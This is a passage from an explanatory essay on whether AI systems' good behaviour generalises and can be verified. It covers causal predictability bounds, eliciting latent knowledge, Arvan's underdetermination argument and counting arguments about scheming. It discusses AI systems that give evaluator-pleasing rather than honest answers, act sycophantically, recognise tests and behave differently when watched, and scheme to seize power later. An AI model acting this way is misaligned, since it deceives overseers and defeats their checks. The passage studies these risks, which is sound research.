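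One solution is to write new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public benchmark. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. But although the text of the problems was new, a model may have seen thousands of others that need the same steps, so solving them is closer to classifying a new photo from a familiar camera than one from an unfamiliar camera.

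A stricter test changes the kind of problem. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) ran such a test on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a typical problem, Anne moves Sally's ball while Sally is out of the room, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Sarangi and Salam used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of three sets of such problems.

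The model improved greatly on familiar kinds of problem. On one set of conversations, its accuracy rose from 27 to 91.5 per cent. But on a fourth set, which it had not trained on, every trained version scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for the untrained model. The model also improved little when the form of the question changed. The version that scored 91.5 per cent had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversations. When asked to list the people who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, it scored 40.9 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 43 per cent.

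Another set shows why a high score on a harder problem may not indicate understanding. Its questions range from first-order (what someone believes) to fourth-order (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
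| order 4 only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

After training on first- to third-order questions, the model did best on fourth-order ones, which it had never seen. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems on its own, because the model did worse on first-order questions. Someone who can follow four nested beliefs should find it easier to follow one. Training only on fourth-order questions made the model much worse on first-order ones. Since the stories come from templates, Sarangi and Salam think the model learned patterns in them that help more with higher-order questions, though they did not identify the patterns.

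This study used one small model and at most a few thousand training examples, so it does not show what larger models can do. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so a system has to find out what each one requires by playing it. People can solve all the games used for scoring. The Foundation restricts access to those games, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

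According to the Foundation, the best score for a leading model at the launch was 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. The rise shows that systems of this kind can handle unfamiliar games, although the opposite conclusion seemed natural in March. It is less clear how they improved, because developers can train on similar games even if they never see the scored ones, and the results do not separate the effect of this practice from a more general ability to learn.

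The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The 62.7 per cent comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model has in view. The weights were the same in both tests, so most of the shortfall on the standard harness seems to have come from how the system handled its record of the game rather than an inability to work out the rules.

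## How far does observed behaviour predict an agent's behaviour elsewhere?

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and watched their agents to find out which rule they followed. Developers cannot always run such a test before deployment, because a mistake might do too much damage or nobody may have thought of the relevant change. They then have to predict what an agent will do in a new environment from what it did in the old one. Bellot and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, calculated how much an observer can conclude in a favourable case, where the agent is competent and the observer knows its goal.

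### A competent agent with a known goal

The analysis treats the agent as if it acted on a world model, which specifies what causes what. It takes the agent's beliefs to be whatever that model implies.

Bellot and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is that the agent chooses the action that its model predicts will bring the most utility, which the observer can measure. The second is that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment. The observer has unlimited data on what followed each action there, so the agent must have tried them all.

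Suppose the environment changes, and the agent and the observer both know what the change is, but the observer does not know what the agent's world model predicts about it. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action because the same alternative is better under every world model that fits the training data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the action ruled out is the dangerous one.

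In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its utility is the share of patients who recover. The observer has the following data from training.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| normal blood pressure, recovers | 40% | 20% |
| normal blood pressure, does not recover | 0% | 20% |
| abnormal blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| abnormal blood pressure, does not recover | 40% | 40% |

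Overall, 60 per cent of patients recover with A and 40 per cent with B, so the agent prefers A in training. Its developers then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone normal blood pressure. As in the earlier blood pressure example, the data only put bounds on the result, because any share of the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure the second drug changes might recover. The recovery rate could be from 40 to 100 per cent with A, and from 20 to 80 per cent with B.

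The agent's preference gap for A over B is the utility it expects from A minus the utility it expects from B. The observer knows only that this gap is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and that the gap for B over A is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

For example, two complete world models can both match every number in the table. In one, 80 per cent of patients on the second drug would recover with A and 20 per cent with B. In the other, 40 per cent would recover with A and 80 per cent with B. Agents with these models behave identically in training, but the first would keep prescribing A and the second would switch to B.

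### How common must the new setting have been?

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let S be the share of training cases that already had the new setting, such as normal blood pressure, and let R be the share that had it and also ended well. Each action has its own S and R. In the new environment, the utility of an action is at least R, if all the other cases end badly, and at most R + 1 − S, if they all end well. The observer can therefore rule out B in favour of A exactly when

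R_A > R_B + (1 − S_B).

A's advantage among the cases that already had the new setting must exceed the share of cases that lacked it under B. In the medical example, the advantage is 0.2 and the share is 0.6.

Since R_A cannot exceed S_A, and R_B cannot be less than zero, the condition can hold only if

S_A + S_B > 1.

When the setting was equally common under both actions, the guaranteed gap can be positive only if the setting occurred in more than half of the training cases. In the medical example, only 40% of the patients given each treatment had normal blood pressure. Even if A had cured every patient with normal blood pressure and B had cured none, the guaranteed gap would have been 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2.

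A common setting is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that 90 per cent of training patients had normal blood pressure, and that those who recovered made up 80 per cent of all cases under A and 30 per cent under B. With the second drug, at least 80 per cent of patients would recover under A and at most 40 per cent under B, so the observer can rule out B. But if they had made up 50 per cent of all cases under both treatments, either treatment could have the higher recovery rate with the second drug.

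The full theorem also covers an agent that receives some information about each case before it decides, such as a test result. Let C be the share of training cases with both that result and the new setting, and let R now count only the good outcomes among them. The lowest and highest utilities become

R / (C + 1 − S) and (R + 1 − S) / (C + 1 − S).

The extremes arise when every case that lacked the setting in training has that test result in the new environment, and these cases all end badly or all end well. Without such information, C equals S and the formulas reduce to the earlier ones. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails, they can construct two world models that fit the data but lead to different choices, so further analysis of the same data would not help.

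This requirement is much stricter than Aaronson and colleagues' overlap condition for learning. Their learner could make up for a small overlap with a larger sample, because the correct rule stayed the same. Here the observer already has unlimited data, but patients whose blood pressure is normal without a drug may still differ in unrecorded ways from those who need one. If a setting such as a yellow pixel or a coin in a new place never occurred in training, S is 0 for every action and the guaranteed gap is −1, the lowest possible value.

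### Assumptions that change the bounds

An observer who knows more about causes can predict more. If nothing unrecorded influences both blood pressure and recovery, patients with normal blood pressure in training are representative of everyone who takes the second drug. Among those patients, everyone given A recovered, as did half of those given B. Under this assumption, the gap in recovery rates is exactly 0.5, and a grounded agent that also makes the assumption will choose A. Bellot and colleagues analyse a weaker version, in which the assumption holds only among patients who are alike in a recorded respect such as age group. Recovery rates within each group then stay the same in the new setting, but the size of each group may change. The weaker assumption narrows the bounds but does not always determine the agent's choice.

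Watching the agent in several environments also helps. Suppose a new clinic prescribes a strict diet along with the second drug. In ordinary training, 60 per cent of patients had normal blood pressure, but only 30 per cent both had normal blood pressure and followed the diet. The shares for the two treatments add up to 0.6, so the observer cannot exclude either treatment. If the agent was also grounded in a clinic that put everyone on the diet, and 60 per cent of patients there had normal blood pressure, the shares add up to 1.2, and the observer may then be able to exclude a treatment.

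Other changes make prediction harder. The table shows the guaranteed gaps that Bellot and colleagues calculated for variants of the medical example.

| What the observer knows or assumes | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| correct predictions in training, known goal, second drug | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| the agent's predictions may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| the agent has its own notion of recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
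| blood pressure changes for unknown reasons, and 90% of patients now have the relevant level | −0.55 | −1 |
| blood pressure changes in an unknown way, with no new data | −1 | −1 |

For the second row, they allowed the agent's probabilities to differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.1, so up to 10 per cent of the probability may be in the wrong place. They also considered an agent that notices only utility differences larger than some amount λ. To rule out an action for such an agent, the observer needs a guaranteed gap greater than λ rather than zero.

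The third row matters most for alignment, because training may give an agent a goal that only resembles the intended one. The calculation assumes that the agent counts at least 90 per cent of recoveries, by the observer's measure, as successes. The guaranteed gap for A over B is then 0.9·R_A − 1, which is never positive, so this assumption alone cannot rule out any action. The agent might also count patients who do not recover as successes, so the observer must also assume that this is rare. If the agent counts at least 90 per cent of failures as failures, the gap in the example where 90 per cent of patients had normal blood pressure is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.26, and the observer can rule out B again.

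Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden however much the observer sees. Suppose 70 per cent of male patients recover, and the observer wants to know how many of these same men the agent believes would have recovered had they been women. The training data fit any answer from none to all. Some definitions of fairness depend on this comparison, so the observer cannot tell from the data whether the agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

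Bellot and colleagues exclude an agent's answers to questions about its future actions from their analysis, because it is not obvious that those answers match what it will do.

### Training an agent to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how developers could train a system to give answers they can trust. The example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a system to report such facts.

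A natural method is to add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this method might produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If people make no mistakes in the simple cases, both reporters give the same answers there, so they have the same training error. They disagree when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

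*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. Its main example is an AI that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Some questions concern sunshine, which is not measured. Sunshine is therefore a latent variable for the developers, who can judge these answers only by what they infer from the measurements. The agent may infer sunshine better than the developers do, even from the same measurements.

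An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report may be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that honest and truthful answers are the same for a capable enough agent whose observations determine the answer. Their proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents learn accurate causal models. As the agent's model approaches the true one, the probability it gives to the correct answer approaches 1, and once this is above one half, the answer it considers most probable is correct. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a good way to train honesty, provided that developers can recognise them.

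### Why perfect feedback leaves two possibilities

Suppose the developers judge sunshine by the rain gauge, assuming that dry days are sunny and wet days are overcast, and this holds throughout training. After deployment, the gauge jams at zero. The agent learns of the fault, as it does with a jammed wind gauge in one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, but its evaluators do not. An honest agent then relies on the temperature and wind, whereas an evaluation simulator gives whatever answer it expects the evaluators to accept.

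| Day | Evaluator's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| training, dry | sunny | sunny | sunny |
| training, wet | overcast | overcast | overcast |
| deployment, wet, gauge shows zero | sunny | overcast | sunny |

Both agents earn full reward in training, and the feedback contains no errors. Friedl and colleagues derive their impossibility theorem from a more general result about goals. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a causal diagram that includes the agent's decisions and utility. Training is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution.

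They then define goal misgeneralisation causally. An agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for the training objective in every training distribution, but in some new distribution it is optimal for another objective and does very badly on the training one. The definition is meant to separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but taken literally it does not fully do so. If the other objective gives every outcome the same utility, every policy is optimal for it, so even an agent that acts at random in the new environment meets the definition. The definition has to exclude such trivial objectives, much as Langosco and colleagues needed a prior over possible goals to tell a wrong goal from incompetence.

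The general result has a short proof. If training is ambiguous between the intended and unintended objectives, an agent that is optimal everywhere for the unintended one is also optimal for the intended one throughout training. A training strategy that may produce any agent with optimal training behaviour may therefore produce this one. In a new environment where the two objectives favour different behaviour, the agent does badly by the intended standard. In the ELK theorem, the intended objective rewards the most probable answer, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the two are indistinguishable there.

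More feedback of the same kind could make matters worse. Suppose training continues after the gauge jams, and 30 per cent of days are wet. The honest agent now earns a reward on only 70 per cent of questions, while the simulator still earns one on every question. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest. If the evaluator instead misjudges one answer in ten at random, and nobody can predict which, the honest agent may still earn the most reward.

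Economists have designed auctions and scoring rules that make it profitable to reveal private information. These mechanisms reward honesty each time, but a deployed system must answer honestly when nobody can check or reward its answers.

### What the theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result by saying that no training strategy based only on behaviour and feedback produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem also assumes that the strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training. They define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if "for all the developers know" it may produce either.

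This definition comes close to assuming the conclusion. If developers have no reason to exclude any agent that is optimal in training, they cannot exclude the evaluation simulator once someone has shown that it is optimal. The theorem does not show that training algorithms are indifferent among optimal agents. An algorithm might always produce honest agents, and its developers could still be uncertain because they did not know this. The theorem also gives no probability of honesty, since it is compatible with honest agents in 99 per cent of training runs or in 1 per cent.

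It also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues regard a mismatch between these variables as a central part of the problem. In their vault example, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the room or in a thief's bag, while the predictor might record what is at each point in space. Translating between the two is easy here, because a program can look up which points contain the diamond. If the predictor used concepts that match nothing in human thought, it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer.

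To test whether an agent is predicting the evaluator's verdict, developers could jam the gauge without telling the evaluator. An agent that still answers "overcast" on wet days is not merely predicting that verdict. But it might be predicting what the developers, who know about the jam, would accept. In cases that the developers cannot judge either, the test cannot distinguish this from honesty.

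### Could inductive bias favour honesty?

When several agents would behave the same way in training, the inductive bias of training determines which one it produces. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural rule to learn, since the predictor already represents what is happening, but they could not say which reporter training would find. They also looked for penalties that would favour the translator and concluded that the ones they considered were insufficient. A preference for simple rules could favour either reporter, because the human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions and the translator needs a way to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. Converting the concepts may be harder if they are unfamiliar.

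Some experiments suggest that bias can help. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' mistakes. This does not contradict the theorem about predictable mistakes, which covers only agents that are optimal in training. A model that avoids mistakes in its training answers has not fitted those answers perfectly.

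Harris and colleagues tried to influence the outcome by telling a model how reliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, they trained a model on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, each labelled with its viewpoint, then tested it with the label "unbiased". None of the training articles had that label, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about unbiased writing. It treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. But the model had scored 82.0 per cent before any partisan training. A language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles scored the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

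The other experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and a label described how suggestible the evaluator was. At test, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The rate of wrong agreement was 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels and 47.6 per cent for one trained with shuffled labels.

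This is only partly like ELK, because training had already rewarded honesty under the stricter labels. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more than agreeing, and the model only had to extend that pattern to an even stricter label. In ELK, the honest agent and the simulator earn the same reward throughout training, and no label separates them. Even with honesty rewarded in training, the method worked in only six of nine runs with different random seeds. In the other three, the model stayed about as sycophantic as before.

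### Could access to internals break the tie?

The impossibility theorem covers strategies that depend only on what the agent does. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about models that can detect when someone is testing them, and argues that ruling out more possibilities requires information beyond inputs and outputs. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator behave alike in training but compute their answers differently, so it might be possible to tell them apart by looking inside them.

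Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. For example, two situations could produce identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. A human simulator must give the same answers in both because it uses only what a person would see, while a direct translator can use the predictor's internal state to tell them apart. The reward would therefore count against a pure human simulator, but a reporter can respond to a hidden difference without describing it correctly.

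Another approach is to look for the agent's beliefs directly. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which researchers predicted from a language model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was misleading. The forum post *two challenges for elk* points out that a system's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other representations. For example, an evaluation simulator has to represent what the evaluator will conclude about the weather, and it may also represent the actual weather. If researchers search its internal activity for a signal that matches the correct answers in training, both representations match perfectly. Like the training, the search can't distinguish between them unless the researchers include cases where they know the evaluator is wrong.

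## Does underdetermination make alignment impossible to verify?

Two hypotheses about a model can match everything researchers have checked and still predict different things in the next case, whether the researchers test its behaviour or look inside it. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, concludes in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) that nobody can ever verify that an AI system is aligned. This Scientific American article summarises what he calls a proof, from a longer paper in the journal *AI & Society*.

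### Arvan's argument

In outline, the argument of the longer paper runs as follows:

1. A large language model could have learned any of a practically unlimited number of functions, or rules for responding to prompts and situations. It is too complex for researchers to read the function off, so they have to infer it from what they observe of the model's answers and internal activity.
2. They can observe only a tiny share of the situations the model might face. No model has ever had power over humanity, for instance, so no test has covered that case.
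3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many others fit equally well but lead to harmful behaviour after some date or under some new condition.
4. So researchers can never reliably infer that a model has learned the aligned function.
5. Because the misaligned functions are so much more numerous, a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

Arvan compares a model that tells people the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. That date has passed, but the example works with any later date. The second model is like "grue" because every test before the change gives the same result for both models.

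The ambiguity about which rule a model has learned doesn't depend on the model's size, since it also arises for two rules about one pixel. Arvan nevertheless emphasises size, comparing chess, which has more possible games than there are atoms in the universe, with a chatbot that has about 1.75 trillion adjustable parameters and can receive any prompt anyone thinks up. Size does support his claim that nobody can simply read off what a model has learned.

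### Plus and quus

Arvan also draws on a problem about following rules, which Saul Kripke found in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. Now define another operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

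Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus, an operation that gives 5 for 68 + 57 instead of 125. Kripke asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition by "plus" all along, and not quus. His doubt goes further than Goodman's riddle about which hypothesis the evidence supports, because he asks whether there is any fact for the evidence to support. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* concludes from this that a model based only on finite past uses cannot capture what "plus" means.

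A trained network's weights determine what it will output for 68 + 57 (or how probable each output is), even if nobody has asked it yet. But the weights alone don't settle whether a network that outputs 5 is following quus or adding badly. Kripke raised a similar objection to the idea that a person's dispositions settle what they mean, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. The distinction matters to someone who wants to know whether a failure comes from a wrong goal or a lack of skill, but the output is the same either way. Arvan argues that even though there is a fact about what the network will do, nobody can find it out in time.

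### Evidence other than tests

A reply to the forum question *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, which raises much the same argument, points out that engineers do not rely on tests alone. In 1994 Intel spent 475 million dollars on a recall because one of its processors sometimes divided numbers wrongly. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs, so testing a divider on all of them would take about 10^22 years at a billion pairs per second. Intel therefore turned to formal verification, which proves from a circuit's design that it works for every input. According to the reply, Intel had gone 30 years without another major recall over a design error.

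So a huge number of untested cases does not by itself make verification impossible. But Intel's engineers had an exact definition of correct division and a circuit that people had designed. Nobody has a comparable definition of aligned behaviour, and training does not produce a design that people can follow. The reply concedes that a reliable method for superhuman AI is much harder to achieve. A classical theorem also shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its outputs will always meet a given condition. The theorem does not rule out proving this about a particular program, or building one for which the proof is easy.

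Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks work inside. Arvan says this research supplies only more observations, which are also consistent with misaligned functions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* partly supports him. Its requirements for an internal representation to count as a belief include both the information the representation carries and its connection to action. Researchers who accept this cannot identify a model's beliefs without also studying what the model does.

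*You Are What You Eat* (2025) responds to the claim that understanding networks is intractable. It cites the interpretable structure that researchers have found in large models using sparse autoencoders, and concludes that the open question is how far such understanding can go. It also acknowledges that the degree needed for safety may be out of reach. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes heuristic arguments, which fall between interpretability and formal proof. A heuristic argument would estimate a model's behaviour from its structure, but unlike a proof, it could be overturned by new considerations. Heuristic arguments are less ambitious than proofs, but in the example of the diamond in the vault, one might show whether a model predicts a reassuring camera image because the diamond is safe or because someone will tamper with the camera.

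### Bridges, medicines and friends

If Arvan's argument works for AI, it seems to work for every other inference from past observations. The forum question applies it to gravity. Our observations so far fit the theory that gravity will stop next year, the theory that it will stop the year after, and so on. Similarly, a bridge that has held so far might collapse under its 10,000th lorry, and a medicine that has been harmless so far might become harmful next March. If such alternatives are enough to make an inference unreliable, engineers and doctors have the same problem as AI developers, and the problem isn't specific to AI.

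The person who asked the forum question anticipates this. They think we may assume that the simplest explanation is right about nature, but not about language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences. This is partly right. Engineers know enough about steel to say that a bridge does not respond to the date, whereas a language model can. When Betley and colleagues told their Terminator model that the year was 1984, it switched to destructive goals. But that experiment is also evidence about which rules models are likely to learn, and someone who accepts it as evidence has already given up the principle that finite observations never support claims about untested conditions.

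Arvan thinks that police, armies and social practices keep people's behaviour adequately aligned by rewarding good behaviour and deterring or correcting bad behaviour, and that the same applies to AI. However, the evidence that deterrence works on a system also comes from the past. That evidence fits a system that yields to deterrence only until it gains power over humanity as well as it fits one that always yields. Deterrence is also least useful in the case that worries him most, where the system is stronger than the police.

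### From the number of hypotheses to their probability

The last step of Arvan's argument infers that misalignment is probable because misaligned functions are numerous. But infinitely many hypotheses can share a very small probability. Suppose an observer gives "always safe" a probability of one half and divides the other half among "dangerous from day 1", "dangerous from day 2" and so on, with 2^−(n+1) for day n. Ten safe days refute ten of these alternatives. Infinitely many remain, but they started with only 2^−11 between them, so the probability of "always safe" rises to

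0.5 / (0.5 + 2^−11) = 0.999.

The observer could not have given all the alternatives the same probability. If each had the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

One can avoid infinity by counting situations instead. Suppose a model will face 20 situations and act either safely or dangerously in each. Only one of the 2^20 combinations is safe throughout, so if all are equally probable, the chance of complete safety is about one in a million. But equal starting probabilities rule out learning, as in the counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues. Even after the model behaves safely in 19 situations, the probability that it behaves safely in the last is still one half. The assumption that makes misalignment look nearly certain therefore also means that past safe behaviour, whether a model's or a person's, is no evidence about future behaviour.

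The figure of 0.999 also depends on an assumption, because the observer's probabilities make late changes very unlikely from the start. Tests cannot rule out an alternative whose trigger they cannot reproduce. An observer might give "always safe" a probability of 90 per cent and "safe until it gains power" 10 per cent. Both hypotheses predict success in every test, so the 10 per cent remains after a million successes. To lower it, the observer needs some other reason to think that training would not produce such a rule. Arvan's example is well chosen because a system with goals of its own might have a reason to wait until it had power, whereas an arbitrary date gives a system no reason to change its behaviour.

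### Counting schemers

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it pursue that goal later. Fewer goals would lead a system to do well without scheming. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

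Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct a parallel argument that neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else. For 100 new photos of cats and dogs, there are 2^100 possible sets of labels. All are compatible with perfect performance in training, but only one is entirely correct. By this counting, a trained network should do no better than chance on the new photos. Networks usually do far better, so something must be wrong with the form of the argument.

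Belrose and Pope say that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that each possibility should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about a random chord, a straight line that joins two points on a circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The answer is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it there, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. There is no correct answer without knowing how the chord is drawn.

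Similarly, one can't infer much about what training produces from the number of possible goals without knowing how training selects among them. The work on simplicity bias showed that even a single artificial neuron with random weights computes some functions far more often than others.

Carlsmith had separated this strict counting argument from a "hazy" one, which he gave more weight. The hazy argument is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a specific reason to expect otherwise. In reply to Belrose and Pope, he asked what someone should have thought before anyone knew whether trained networks overfit. He thinks it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, even though trained networks mostly turned out not to overfit. On this view, a hazy count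 can be a fair starting point that later evidence overturns. He distinguished this from the claim that good generalisation is itself evidence that training disfavours schemers, which would need its own argument.

Belrose told other critics that indifference reasoning could save the counting argument only if two claims were added. The first is goal realism, the view that a system's goals are real things inside it, beyond its patterns of behaviour. The second is the philosopher Michael Huemer's principle that indifference should apply only to the variables that are most basic in explaining the rest. Given both claims, one could spread probability evenly over goals, because goals would explain the behaviour. Belrose and Pope also reject goal realism. Some readers objected that "no evidence" in their title was too strong, and Belrose replied that the phrase is a fair way to describe a negligible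 amount of evidence.

Belrose and Pope are right about the strict counting argument. Their parallel with memorisation is weaker against the hazy one, because the bias that stops networks from memorising is a preference for simple functions, and it isn't obvious that a schemer's function is complicated. Other reasons to consider scheming don't depend on counting. For example, job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives when others are choosing among them, and training also selects among models. None of these arguments establishes how probable scheming is, and they certainly don't support Arvan's conclusion that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

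### When the system can recognise a test

Inspecting a bridge doesn't change how it behaves, but Arvan says that language models already detect when they are being tested and give the answers they predict the testers want. He adds that a misaligned system's best strategy is to hide its goals, so developers would probably discover them only after it had done harm.

People disagree about how to interpret current models' behaviour under testing. In a forum exchange titled *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant attributes the odd behaviour to habits that were useful in training and serve no goal outside it. Another thinks the evidence across models increasingly contradicts this. *Generalization and caution agenda* avoids the question of goals by treating the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift. A system that acts on that difference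 can behave well in every supervised case and badly elsewhere, whatever its reasons.

The more reliably the system recognises a test, the less the test can then reveal. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is a schemer. Suppose also that a schemer recognises each test independently with the same probability, and misbehaves in every test it fails to recognise. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that a model that passes every test is a schemer.

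| Probability that a schemer recognises a test | After 50 passed tests | After 1,000 passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 6.3% | 0.0005% |
| 99.9% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

This method exposes a schemer that is slightly careless but cannot catch one that never makes a mistake. The calculation also overstates how well the tests work, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others like it. A cautious schemer might also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested. The bottom row corresponds to a theorem in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which shows that systems with different underlying aims can be indistinguishable under any given behavioural test if they respond to being evaluated. The paper describes this as a limit on what people can infer, so they can still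 constrain what a system does. It recommends treating a test result as a bound on behaviour under the tested conditions.

### Generalisation without room for mistakes

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a later version of the problem that does not depend on infinite lists of hypotheses. Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI could take control from people and its developers are relying on it to decline. Developers can train and test the system only on safe inputs, because they may not get a second try if it fails on a dangerous one. So they need good behaviour to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones the first time, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

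Carlsmith does not think that underdetermination alone makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Bob's record would also fit someone who is harmless only until he gets the chance, but Carlsmith knows Bob well and knows a good deal about people in general. Engineers also landed people on the moon without first practising the whole landing there. And the AI needs to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

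Further difficulties make an AI harder to trust than Bob. Developers may misjudge its behaviour even on safe inputs, for example if its work is too complicated for them to follow, and may then reward it for lying or cheating. They may also recognise bad behaviour but be unable to train it away. For instance, current models are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get them to ignore their restrictions, even though developers can see that the resulting answers are wrong.

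Some inputs are unavailable for reasons other than danger. Nobody can show a model a genuine factorisation of RSA-2048, a number so large that no one has managed to factor it, and tasks that take months are too slow to train on in large numbers. The supply of safe inputs also shrinks as systems become more capable. A system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, so developers would have no safe way to study its new abilities.

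The AI may also be working against the people who study it. Carlsmith notes that very few sciences face this problem, which separates advanced AI from technologies such as nuclear reactors. An adversarial AI leaves less margin for error than the other difficulties. A model that sometimes cheats on tasks because of a flawed reward may still refuse to seize power, whereas a scheming model is already looking for an opportunity to do so. Finally, developers understand little of how current systems work internally, and more advanced ones may use concepts that people cannot grasp.

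In other respects, developers have better evidence about an AI than anyone has about Bob. They can run the same model on an enormous range of prompts, change one detail at a time, and repeat these tests after every change in training. Carlsmith thinks that with enough help from other AI systems, researchers could develop theories that predict how a model will act on new inputs. He would first try to establish that the model is not faking its good behaviour. The model could still fail on dangerous inputs for other reasons, but developers could then look for similar failures on safe inputs without the model trying to hide them.

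### Proof, high confidence and tolerable risk

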